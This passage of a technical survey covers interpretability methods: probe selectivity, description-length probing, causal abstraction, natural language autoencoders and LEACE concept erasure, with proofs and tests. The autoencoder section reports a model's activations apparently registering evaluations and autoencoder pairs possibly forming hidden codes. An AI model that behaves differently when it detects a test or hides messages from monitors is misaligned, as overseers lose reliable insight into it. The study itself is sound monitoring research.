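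| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. High accuracy from a probe that can learn almost any assignment of tags to words is poor evidence that ELMo's representations are organised by part of speech. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, although that probe also memorised most of the random tags.

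Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. For probes with hidden layers, Hewitt and Liang found that making the hidden layer much smaller improved selectivity more than dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, which had little effect.

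A control task can reveal when a probe memorises its labels, but not when the probe's hidden layer computes them by combining two facts, as happened with the probe on Othello-GPT. Even a highly selective probe may therefore be decoding something other than the property its labels name.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard an attribute is to decode as well as how accurately a probe decodes it. In its setup, two people have the same representations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the sender doesn't use the representations, a label with $K$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.

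In one version of the method, the sender transmits a small first batch at this price. Both people train the same probe on that batch, and the sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ now costs only $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger batches. If the batches end at examples $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length is

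$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1},\dots,x_{t_{i+1}}\big).$$

A probe that needs many examples predicts the early batches badly, which makes the message longer even if its final accuracy is high. Usable information doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs. On Hewitt and Liang's tasks, Voita and Titov found that the random tags took several times as many bits to encode as the real ones, even for probes that were almost equally accurate on both. Changing the probe's settings or random seed also affected code length less than accuracy.

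Neither method separates information the network has computed from information already available in a simpler source. The word itself is often enough to predict part of speech. For example, "the" is nearly always a determiner. The older practice was to probe a baseline as well, such as vectors that depend only on the word, and subtract its score from the layer's. This can mislead when the layer and the baseline hold different information. For example, a deep layer might no longer encode the identity of most words but still distinguish "love" the noun from "love" the verb. A probe on that layer might score below the baseline, and the subtraction would suggest that the layer adds nothing.

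Hewitt and colleagues avoid this with conditional probing, which measures what the layer adds to the baseline. Using word vectors as the baseline, they found that part-of-speech information is accessible at deeper layers than earlier experiments had suggested.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

A successful probe doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe reads, so many researchers now also intervene on activations. Sutter and colleagues found that the choice of decoder class causes the same problem for interventions.

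They examined causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. In their main language task, a sentence introduces two people and ends just before naming the one who receives something from the other. The proposed algorithm first determines whether the names follow the pattern ABAB ("A and B … A gave to B") or ABBA ("A and B … B gave to A"). It then answers B in the first case and A in the second.

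To test whether a language model works this way, researchers look for a reversible function, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into the same number of new variables. They choose some of these variables to represent the order of the names. They run the model on two sentences, copy the chosen variables from one run into the other, convert all the variables back into activations and let the model finish. If the model implements the algorithm, its answer should change exactly as the algorithm's would after the same replacement. The share of cases in which the answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train the map to maximize this accuracy, and until recently they mostly used linear maps.

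Sutter and colleagues prove that once the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the neurons can be divided into groups whose order matches the order of the algorithm's steps;
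- the network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved something close to the second condition for trained language models. The third condition can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that, in practice, language models can produce every token in their vocabulary.

These two conditions make the match possible. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up the input and calculate the algorithm's variable itself. If every output has some activations that lead to it, the map can supply activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

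The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, but in the experiments, training found one easily. The nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks, and the models were from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly, although none of them could do the task or met the theorem's last condition. The two smallest models still couldn't do the task after training, yet the maps aligned them with the algorithm, though less accurately than before training.

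A smaller experiment used a three-layer network that takes two pairs of vectors and judges whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. Linear maps gave much lower accuracy at the third layer than at the earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with a nonlinear map. The linear results alone might suggest that the network holds the result of each comparison in the earlier layers and then loses it. On a random version of this network, the most complex maps scored over 80%.

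The map got perfect scores on the language task, but it did badly on the test sentences when they had no names in common with the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues conclude that an analysis should check whether its map generalises beyond the training patterns, which an ordinary random split of the data tests only weakly.

They call the choice between missing nonlinear information and matching everything the non-linear representation dilemma, and they propose resolving it case by case. A researcher with reason to believe that the relevant features are linear may restrict the map to linear functions. Otherwise, the researcher has to examine the trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

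The 410-million-parameter model illustrates that trade-off. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, even when the model's weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only as training advanced. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own, which began to improve around step 3,000. Training therefore made the algorithm easier to find, which can't be detected with a map that works equally well before and after training.

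The comparison doesn't establish how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues say the results make them lean towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task. Description length would put accuracy and complexity on one scale, but Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on this or any other solution in the earlier debate over probes.

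### Decoders that answer in words

The most expressive decoders in current use are themselves language models. *LatentQA* introduces one that is trained on activations paired with questions and answers. It takes another model's activations and answers open-ended questions about them in natural language, whereas an ordinary probe gives one number or label for an attribute chosen beforehand.

Training data of this kind exist only where researchers already know what the activations should contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by using two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector $h$ into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector $\hat h$. The pair trains on how close $\hat h$ comes to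 $h$, so it needs no labels. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. It is 0 for a system that always returns the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

Both copies first learn from another Claude model's summaries of the input text. This brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. The initial training and a penalty for drifting from the initial style together keep the descriptions readable.

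The descriptions are useful mainly because they can point to something nobody thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native speaker of it. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

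A language model can also write a fluent description that is wrong. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so training counts it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts early evidence of this from the programmer Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His decoder's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

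The simplest way to detect invented claims is to compare the descriptions with the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of claims were false, and this share stayed roughly flat while the reconstruction improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, in descriptions of Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more often true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

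*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports a more severe test, in which researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from deliberately false summaries written by a Claude model. They reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68 respectively. Another Claude model judged 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims still implausible after training. Even in the first autoencoder, training on reconstruction lowered the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

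This may be partly because the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started only from the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of a description could therefore be almost entirely wrong without much effect on the score. These autoencoders were small and trained on relatively little data, and Anthropic's produce far more accurate claims, but they show that reconstruction can be good even when the descriptions are false.

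Another possibility is that the two copies develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which they take as evidence against hidden codes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in artificial settings with known contents, jointly trained pairs consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction relied on. The results are compatible, because a paraphrase of a false claim is still false and can carry the same code. Reversing the claims one at a time, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* does, tests more directly whether the reconstruction depends on their meaning.

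Interventions provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activations, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. They also found that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations were more likely to mention being tested during real evaluations than in normal use, and less likely to do so when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that this finding shows only that some internal state tracks the difference between the prompts. A state that registers artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way as a belief about being tested. That seems a fair objection to calling the state a belief, though it could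 still be useful for detecting evaluations.

Conditional probing's baseline problem also applies here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five of their tests of whether the descriptions reveal known facts. Those tests can compare autoencoders, but they don't establish that reading activations adds anything to reading the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore concentrates on attributes that a model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of people who wrote essays in English. To check that the attributes meet this criterion, the paper prompts Qwen3-8B for each one in 32 phrasings, giving the model either the text or the descriptions.

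Despite these faults, Anthropic used such descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims, and they checked what the descriptions suggested with other methods. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

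## Removing an attribute from the reach of every linear decoder

An attribute is linearly guarded, meaning no linear decoder can recover it, if and only if the groups it defines all have the same mean vector. Comparing the group means can therefore prove that an attribute is out of reach of linear decoders, which failed probes cannot do. Researchers can also hide an attribute from all linear decoders at once by editing the vectors until the means match.

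### Earlier linear erasers

In one of the first methods, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) removed hand-picked directions from word vectors, such as the difference between "he" and "she". *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) learned the directions from labelled data instead. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the component that the classifier uses from every vector, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than guessing. On word vectors labelled by gender association, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced R-LACE, which alternates between improving a linear predictor and changing which directions to delete so that the predictor does worse. On BERT vectors of biographies, deleting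 a single direction with R-LACE lowered accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. INLP had to delete about 100 directions to do as well, which lowered accuracy on the person's profession from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% after R-LACE.

For attributes with a few discrete values, such as gender, the evidence in both cases was still that trained classifiers had failed.

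### Equal averages and linear guardedness

The proof came in 2023 with *LEACE*. Let $X$ be the representation, a vector of $d$ activations with a finite mean, and let $Z$ be an attribute with $k$ possible values, each with nonzero probability. Let $Z_j$ be 1 if the attribute has value $j$ and 0 otherwise. Then three conditions are equivalent:

1. $X$ linearly guards $Z$, so under every convex loss no linear decoder has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.
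2. Every group has the same mean vector: $\mathbb E[X\mid Z=j]=\mathbb E[X]$ for all $j$.
3. Every activation has zero covariance with every indicator: $\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,Z_j)=0$ for all $i$ and $j$.

The second and third conditions are the same condition written in two ways, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,Z_j)=P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb E[X_i\mid Z=j]-\mathbb E[X_i]\big).$$

To get from equal means to guardedness, take any linear decoder, with scores $WX+b$, and any loss $L$ that is convex in those scores. Convexity means that the loss at a point between two scores never rises above the straight line joining the losses at those scores. Log loss and squared error both have this property. Jensen's inequality then applies: the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at the average score. Using it within each group gives

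$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E\big[L(WX+b,\,Z)\big] &\ge \mathbb E_Z\big[L(W\,\mathbb E[X\mid Z]+b,\;Z)\big]\\
&=\mathbb E_Z\big[L(W\,\mathbb E[X]+b,\;Z)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the assumption that the means are equal. Its score, $W\,\mathbb E[X]+b$, is the same for every example, so the line equals the loss of a constant prediction. The linear decoder therefore does no better than the best constant prediction.

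The converse is easiest to see for a binary attribute and log loss. Start from the best constant prediction, which gives everyone the probability $p=P(Z=1)$ and has weights $w=0$. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights at that point is

$$\mathbb E\big[(p-Z)\,X\big]=-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z).$$

If the covariance is not zero, moving $w$ slightly in the direction of the covariance lowers the loss, and the resulting decoder beats the best constant prediction. Guardedness therefore requires zero covariance. The argument uses only log loss, so a representation that is guarded against linear decoders under log loss is also guarded under every other convex loss.

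The condition does not depend on how common each value of the attribute is, so the guarantee still holds if the recipient's data contain a different proportion of women, provided the average vector within each group stays the same. The guarantee also covers linear scores trained for another purpose. A linear score for "surgeon", for example, has the same average among women and men, although the share of each group above a given cutoff may differ.

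### Deriving LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal with the smallest possible edit of the form $r(x)=Px+b$, where $P$ is a matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the matrix of covariances between activations and indicators. The edit changes it to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX+b,\,Z)=P\,\Sigma_{XZ},$$

so the edited vectors are linearly guarded exactly when $P$ sends every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the one that deletes everything. LEACE picks the one that minimises the expected squared distance $\mathbb E\|r(X)-X\|^2$, in four steps.

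1. Centre the vector by subtracting the overall mean $\mathbb E[X]$.
2. Whiten it by multiplying by $W=(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix where it can and leaves out directions with no variance. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
3. Find the part of the whitened vector that lies in the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. This is the only part that correlates with the attribute. Call the matrix that extracts it $\Pi$.
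4. Undo the whitening by multiplying by $W^{+}$, and subtract the result from the original vector.

Together these give

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb E[X]\big).$$

To see why no smaller edit works, choose axes for the whitened space so that the first $\ell$ coordinates $t_1,\dots,t_\ell$ span the part that correlates with the attribute. Each centred activation is a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, $\sum_j a_jt_j$. A linear edit replaces it with another weighted sum, $\sum_j c_jt_j$. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the expected squared change is simply

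$$\sum_j(c_j-a_j)^2.$$

Guardedness requires $c_1,\dots,c_\ell$ to be zero and doesn't restrict the other coefficients. The smallest edit therefore leaves the others unchanged, as LEACE does. Without whitening, the sum would contain cross terms, and the smallest edit would be harder to see. The fixed vector $b$ should restore the original mean, since any other shift would add to the distance. The same argument works for each activation separately and in any basis. LEACE is therefore also the smallest edit when some directions count for more than others, as long as the distance comes from an inner product.

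For a binary attribute the formula has a simpler form. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two group means and let $w=\Sigma_{XX}^{+}\delta$, which is the direction of the best least-squares predictor of the attribute. Then

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x)=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mathbb E[X])}{w\cdot\delta}\;\delta.$$

The fraction is a linear estimate of how far the example leans towards one group, and the edit moves the example back along $\delta$ by that amount. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out that any projection that collapses only one direction and makes the attribute linearly unreadable has to collapse $\delta$, so the only remaining choice is how to measure an example's position along $\delta$. If the activations are centred and white, $w$ equals $\delta$ and the formula subtracts the ordinary component along the difference in means. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this special case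 is the same as a common steering method that deletes a concept's direction from the activations to change the model's output.

### Why INLP deletes too much

A two-coordinate example from *LEACE* shows what whitening adds. Let $a$ and $z$ be independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The representation is $(a,\,a+z)$, and $z$ is the attribute. Only the second coordinate has a mean that depends on $z$.

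The simplest remedy sets the second coordinate to zero, which leaves $(a,0)$ and equalises the means with an average squared change of 2. LEACE outputs $(a,a)$, with an average squared change of 1. It cannot keep $z$, but it can restore the rest of the second coordinate because the first coordinate predicts it.

INLP does worse than either. The best linear classifier subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives $z$ exactly. Deleting that direction leaves $a+z/2$ in both coordinates, and the average of this value still depends on $z$. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, so every output is zero and $a$ is lost too. When activations are correlated in this way, the classifier's weights and the difference in means point in different directions. INLP deletes the first direction, but removing $z$ requires deleting the second, which explains why INLP takes so many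 rounds on real embeddings.

For an attribute with k possible values, LEACE has to delete at most k − 1 directions. To remove part of speech, which has 18 tags, from BERT's activations, LEACE deleted 17 directions, while INLP deleted 360 and a classifier could still predict the tags better than the baseline. The two methods can also lead to different conclusions about where a model relies on an attribute. Researchers sometimes test this by erasing the attribute at one layer and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting words. Predictions worsened most at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP. The LEACE result is more believable, because deleting hundreds of directions damages much besides part of speech.

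On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced accuracy in predicting professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%. It is about 100 times faster than R-LACE because it needs only means and covariances, with no training. Some methods that predate the theorem also satisfy its condition, including mean projection, which deletes the component along $\delta$ without whitening, but they change the vectors more than necessary.

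The LEACE edit is an oblique projection, so it can make an individual vector longer, as when $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,1)$ in the example above. Applying it at every layer of a language model in turn made the activations at some layers grow until the computation broke down. Mixing in some of the orthogonal projection solved this. Any such mixture still sends $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero, so the guarantee still holds.

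### Three coordinates

Another small example shows how much can remain after a perfect linear erasure. Let $z$, $u$ and $v$ be independent fair signs, let $z$ be the attribute, and let the representation be

$$x=\Big(z+\frac u2,\;\;v,\;\;zv\Big).$$

A linear decoder can recover $z$ perfectly from the sign of the first coordinate, which is 0.5 or 1.5 when $z=+1$ and $-0.5$ or $-1.5$ when $z=-1$.

All three coordinates have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other, with variances of 5/4, 1 and 1. Whitening therefore only rescales the first. The covariances with $z$ are 1, 0 and 0. The covariance of $zv$ with $z$ is zero because $zv$ times $z$ is $v$, which averages zero. LEACE deletes the first coordinate and leaves the others untouched:

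$$r(x)=(0,\;v,\;zv).$$

LEACE removes the sign $u$ along with $z$, although $u$ is unrelated to the attribute. The only information about $u$ was in the coordinate that LEACE had to delete, and no linear edit could have separated $u$ from $z$.

Four equally likely vectors remain.

| Second coordinate | Third coordinate | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
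| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |

Both groups have mean zero, so by the theorem the best logistic probe gives every vector a probability of one half. Its log loss is 1 bit, the same as without the representation. But the product of the two coordinates is $v\cdot zv=z$, so anyone who multiplies them recovers the attribute without error, just as before the edit.

Whether the two coordinates match determines $z$, but neither coordinate alone gives any information about it. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) extends the argument from Jensen's inequality to such cases. If the groups have the same means and the same averages for all products of up to $N$ activations, no polynomial decoder of degree $N$ can beat a constant prediction under a convex loss. The four vectors don't meet this condition at $N=2$, because the average product of their coordinates is $+1$ in one group and $-1$ in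 the other. Real embeddings contain similar patterns. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to guessing on the word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still got 85.0% right.

A custodian who knows $z$ for every example can preserve $u$. *LEACE* also derives a version for this case, which subtracts each example's own group effect instead of estimating it from the activations. Here it would subtract $z$ from the first coordinate, leaving $u/2$, and would change the vectors less. However, an edit that uses $z$ itself can add information about $z$, which the data processing inequality rules out for edits that use only $x$. He et al. tested an edit of this type on chest X-ray embeddings and found that it made chest tubes easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

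### Accuracy is not a convex loss

As with the one-number embedding, equal means do not keep a linear decoder's accuracy at chance on the four remaining vectors. One linear decoder predicts $z=+1$ if the second and third coordinates add up to more than 1, and $z=-1$ otherwise. It gets every row of the table right except the second, so its accuracy is 75%. This is the best a linear rule can do, because no straight line separates the groups completely, but it is far better than the 50% from guessing.

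This doesn't contradict the theorem. As a logistic decoder, the rule has the score $x_2+x_3-1$. Three of the four vectors get a score of 1 or $-1$ with the correct sign. The fourth, $(-1,-1)$, gets $-3$, which has the wrong sign. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the average loss is 1.44 bits, worse than guessing. Classification accuracy counts the same mistake as one error, however large the score. As a function of the score, this error is a step from 1 to 0, which is not convex, so Jensen's inequality does not apply to it.

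Equal group means put no useful upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a single number is always 0 for one group, while for the other it is 1 in 99% of cases and $-99$ in the remaining 1%. Both means are zero, so the number is linearly guarded. Yet a threshold at 0.5 identifies the group correctly 99.5% of the time when the groups are equally large, and the AUC is 0.99. A proof of linear guardedness does not rule out such a distribution, though few embeddings will look like this.

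Papers have not always distinguished guarantees about convex loss from guarantees about accuracy. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues defined linear guarding as the condition that no linear classifier is more accurate than guessing the most common value. The three-coordinate example fails this definition but meets the later one, which is based on convex losses. *MANCE* (2026), which adds nonlinear steps to LEACE, describes LEACE as "leaving no linear classifier above majority-class accuracy", but the 75% rule shows that this claim is too strong.

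The gap matters less in practice than the extreme case suggests, because attackers usually train linear decoders by minimising log loss or another convex loss. On exactly guarded data, a probe trained with log loss ends up with zero weights. Finding the most accurate linear rule requires a direct search, which is easy with two coordinates but computationally hard in the worst case with thousands. Anyone who needs a limit on accuracy itself should still search for such rules, or prove something stronger than equal means.

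### Fitting data and new data

In practice, LEACE uses group means estimated from a labelled sample. Its guarantee is exact only for that sample, so if a linear probe performs at chance on the sample, that is no evidence that it would do so on new data.

He and colleagues estimate how much signal is left for new examples. Suppose the fitting sample has $n$ examples, a fraction $p$ of which have the attribute, and work in whitened coordinates, where each group has a variance of about 1 in every direction. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in means. The estimate is $\hat\delta=\delta+\xi$, where each coordinate of the error $\xi$ has a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$. The eraser applies a projection $Q$ that collapses $\hat\delta$ to zero. Since $Q\hat\delta=0$, the true difference that survives is

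$$Q\delta=-Q\xi,\qquad \|Q\delta\|^2\approx\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

The residual grows with the number of activations and shrinks with the size of the sample. It does not depend on $\delta$, as long as $\delta$ is large compared with the error, so the residual is no larger for an attribute that was easy to read than for one that was harder to read.

If both groups are normally distributed, a linear score pointing exactly along the residual has an AUC of

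$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a balanced attribute this gives the following values.

| Fitting examples | AUC with 768 activations | AUC with 4,096 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

An attacker will usually do worse, because they have to estimate the residual's direction from labelled examples. He and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a rough upper reference, and it fits their results well. They erased facial attributes from the 768-activation embeddings of four image models, using about 93,000 photographs to fit each eraser. Every linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On photographs of other people, the average AUC for each model was between 0.538 and 0.554.

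Rare attributes are harder to erase because the smaller group's mean is less certain. Only 7.4% of the chest X-rays show a tube. For an eraser fitted on about 11,000 images, the formula gives 0.76, so a hospital could not assume that even linear decoders would fail on new patients.

Some erasures carry over almost perfectly to new data. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent from a model's activations. For a numerical attribute like this, LEACE's guarantee covers only squared error. On galaxies outside the fitting sample, a linear probe explained 90.3% of the variance before erasure, and a newly trained one explained none afterward. However, the model's next attention step made the quantity almost as readable as it was before erasure.

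If $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is right and $\Sigma_{XX}$ is wrong, the edit is larger than necessary but still makes the means equal, provided the whitening matrix is invertible. Stabilising the estimate of $\Sigma_{XX}$ is therefore safe. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) does this by shrinkage, which pulls a noisy covariance estimate towards a simpler one. An error in $\Sigma_{XZ}$ leaves some of the attribute linearly decodable, and the main remedy is more labelled examples.

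A useful test needs three separate sets of people: one to fit the eraser, one to train the attacker's decoder and one to score that decoder. He et al. split their data this way and kept all images of the same person or patient in the same set.

Fitting the eraser on the same embeddings that the custodian will release makes the guarantee exact for the release as a whole, but not for each part of it. If an attacker knows the labels of half the patients, the class means within that half will differ slightly by chance, and the means in the other half must differ in the opposite direction to compensate. The attacker can use that difference to infer the remaining labels. In the extreme case, someone who knows every label but one can find the last by checking which value makes the two means equal.

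The guarantee also lapses if the network changes after the eraser is fitted. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* trains a network to encode data for transmission. If the eraser stays fixed while the encoder keeps training, the encoder can start to represent the private attribute in directions that the eraser does not remove, so the paper refits the eraser every five passes through the training data.

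## Testing an erased representation with nonlinear decoders

A nonlinear decoder can still predict an attribute as accurately after linear erasure as before it. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) measured this on face templates, the vectors that a face recognition system stores for enrolled people. Before erasure, a linear decoder predicted gender with 65.1% balanced accuracy, and a network with four hidden layers reached 95.8%. After erasure with LEACE, the linear decoder scored 48.0%, no better than guessing, and the network scored 96.0%.

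Researchers usually test whether an erased representation is protected against nonlinear decoders by training some and measuring what they recover. It is easy to run this test so badly that the decoders recover nothing, even if the information is still there.

### The adversary that lost during training

One early way to hide an attribute was adversarial training, in which an encoder is trained alongside a classifier called the adversary. The adversary learns to predict the attribute from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to do its main task and make the adversary fail. Once the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, the attribute seems to be gone.

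In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained text encoders against an adversary until it could predict the writers' demographic attributes no better than chance. To check whether the attributes had been removed, they froze the encoders and trained new classifiers on the output. The new classifiers predicted the attributes well above chance.

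Öztürk and colleagues explain that during training, an encoder can move the attribute into directions that the adversary no longer uses. The adversary's failure therefore shows only that one classifier could not recover the attribute while the encoder was changing. A new classifier can train for as long as necessary, because the frozen encoder no longer changes in response.

Öztürk and colleagues reproduced the effect with a variant of their own method, trained at four strengths of the penalty for revealing gender, from 10 to 10,000. The adversary never exceeded 51.8% balanced accuracy, but a new network scored at least 62.2% on the same templates. Raising the penalty didn't help, since by a strength of 1,000 the templates were useless for recognising people but still revealed gender.

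### Running the test

A test that avoids this failure, and several others found since, goes as follows.

1. Freeze the network and the eraser, then train every decoder from scratch on the finished vectors. This keeps the encoder from adapting to the decoder that is supposed to test it.

2. Train the decoders on data the eraser never saw, and score them on people that neither has seen. An eraser can succeed on its fitting sample by construction, and a decoder can score well by recognising a person it has already met. The training data should also resemble the data the recipient holds, since a decoder trained on different photographs may do badly for reasons unrelated to the erasure.

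3. Use several families of decoder in several sizes, and check that each one works on the unedited vectors. Some families fail where others succeed, and some fail because of a bad setting. One of the networks that Öztürk and colleagues tried put every photograph in the larger gender group, because its inputs were not on a common scale and its loss favoured that group.

4. Report the strongest decoder, together with how useful the vectors still are. An average over decoders hides the one that works, and a recipient needs only one. The usefulness score exposes erasers that succeed by destroying everything. At one setting of an earlier method, two templates of the same person had an average similarity of 0.995, and so did templates of different people.

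5. Compare the result with the right guessing rate. In one common dataset of tweets, 63.1% of the authors have the same race label, so a decoder with 63% accuracy has found nothing. In a dataset of biographies with 53.7% men, the same accuracy for gender would be clear leakage. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem, because guessing always scores 50% for two groups and 25% for four.

6. Plot the score against the width of the decoder and the number of labelled examples. If the curve is still rising at the largest setting, the attacker's budget may be what limits the score. A flat curve near the guessing rate is better evidence, but only for the widths and sample sizes on the plot.

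Testing with only one family of decoders can miss information that remains after erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* describes a simpler version of its nonlinear eraser, tested during development, that used a single deep encoder. Neural networks scored at chance when predicting the attribute from this encoder's output, but a support vector machine, which classifies new examples by their similarity to selected training examples, reached about 80% on the same vectors. Reducing the number of dimensions first let the networks do about as well as the support vector machine, because the information was still in the original vectors but in a form that made the networks hard to train.

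A larger decoder can also recover less than a smaller one. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) tried to recover the frequency content of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity, from the embeddings of models trained on such data. For the LaBraM model, a simple decoder that averages the five nearest training examples achieved a correlation 0.756 higher than its controls. The margin was 0.617 for an ordinary neural network and 0.487 for a larger one.

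A tester should also consider what the attacker knows about the eraser. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tests edits meant to make a language model's activations for toxic prompts look like those for harmless ones. After one such edit, new probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8%. The edit was an invertible linear map plus a shift, so an attacker who knew the formula could undo it. With the edit undone, the probes reached 84.9%.

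Öztürk and colleagues found something similar with a method that protects face templates by shuffling blocks of numbers. An attacker who worked out the original order of the larger blocks could read the attributes almost as well as from unprotected templates.

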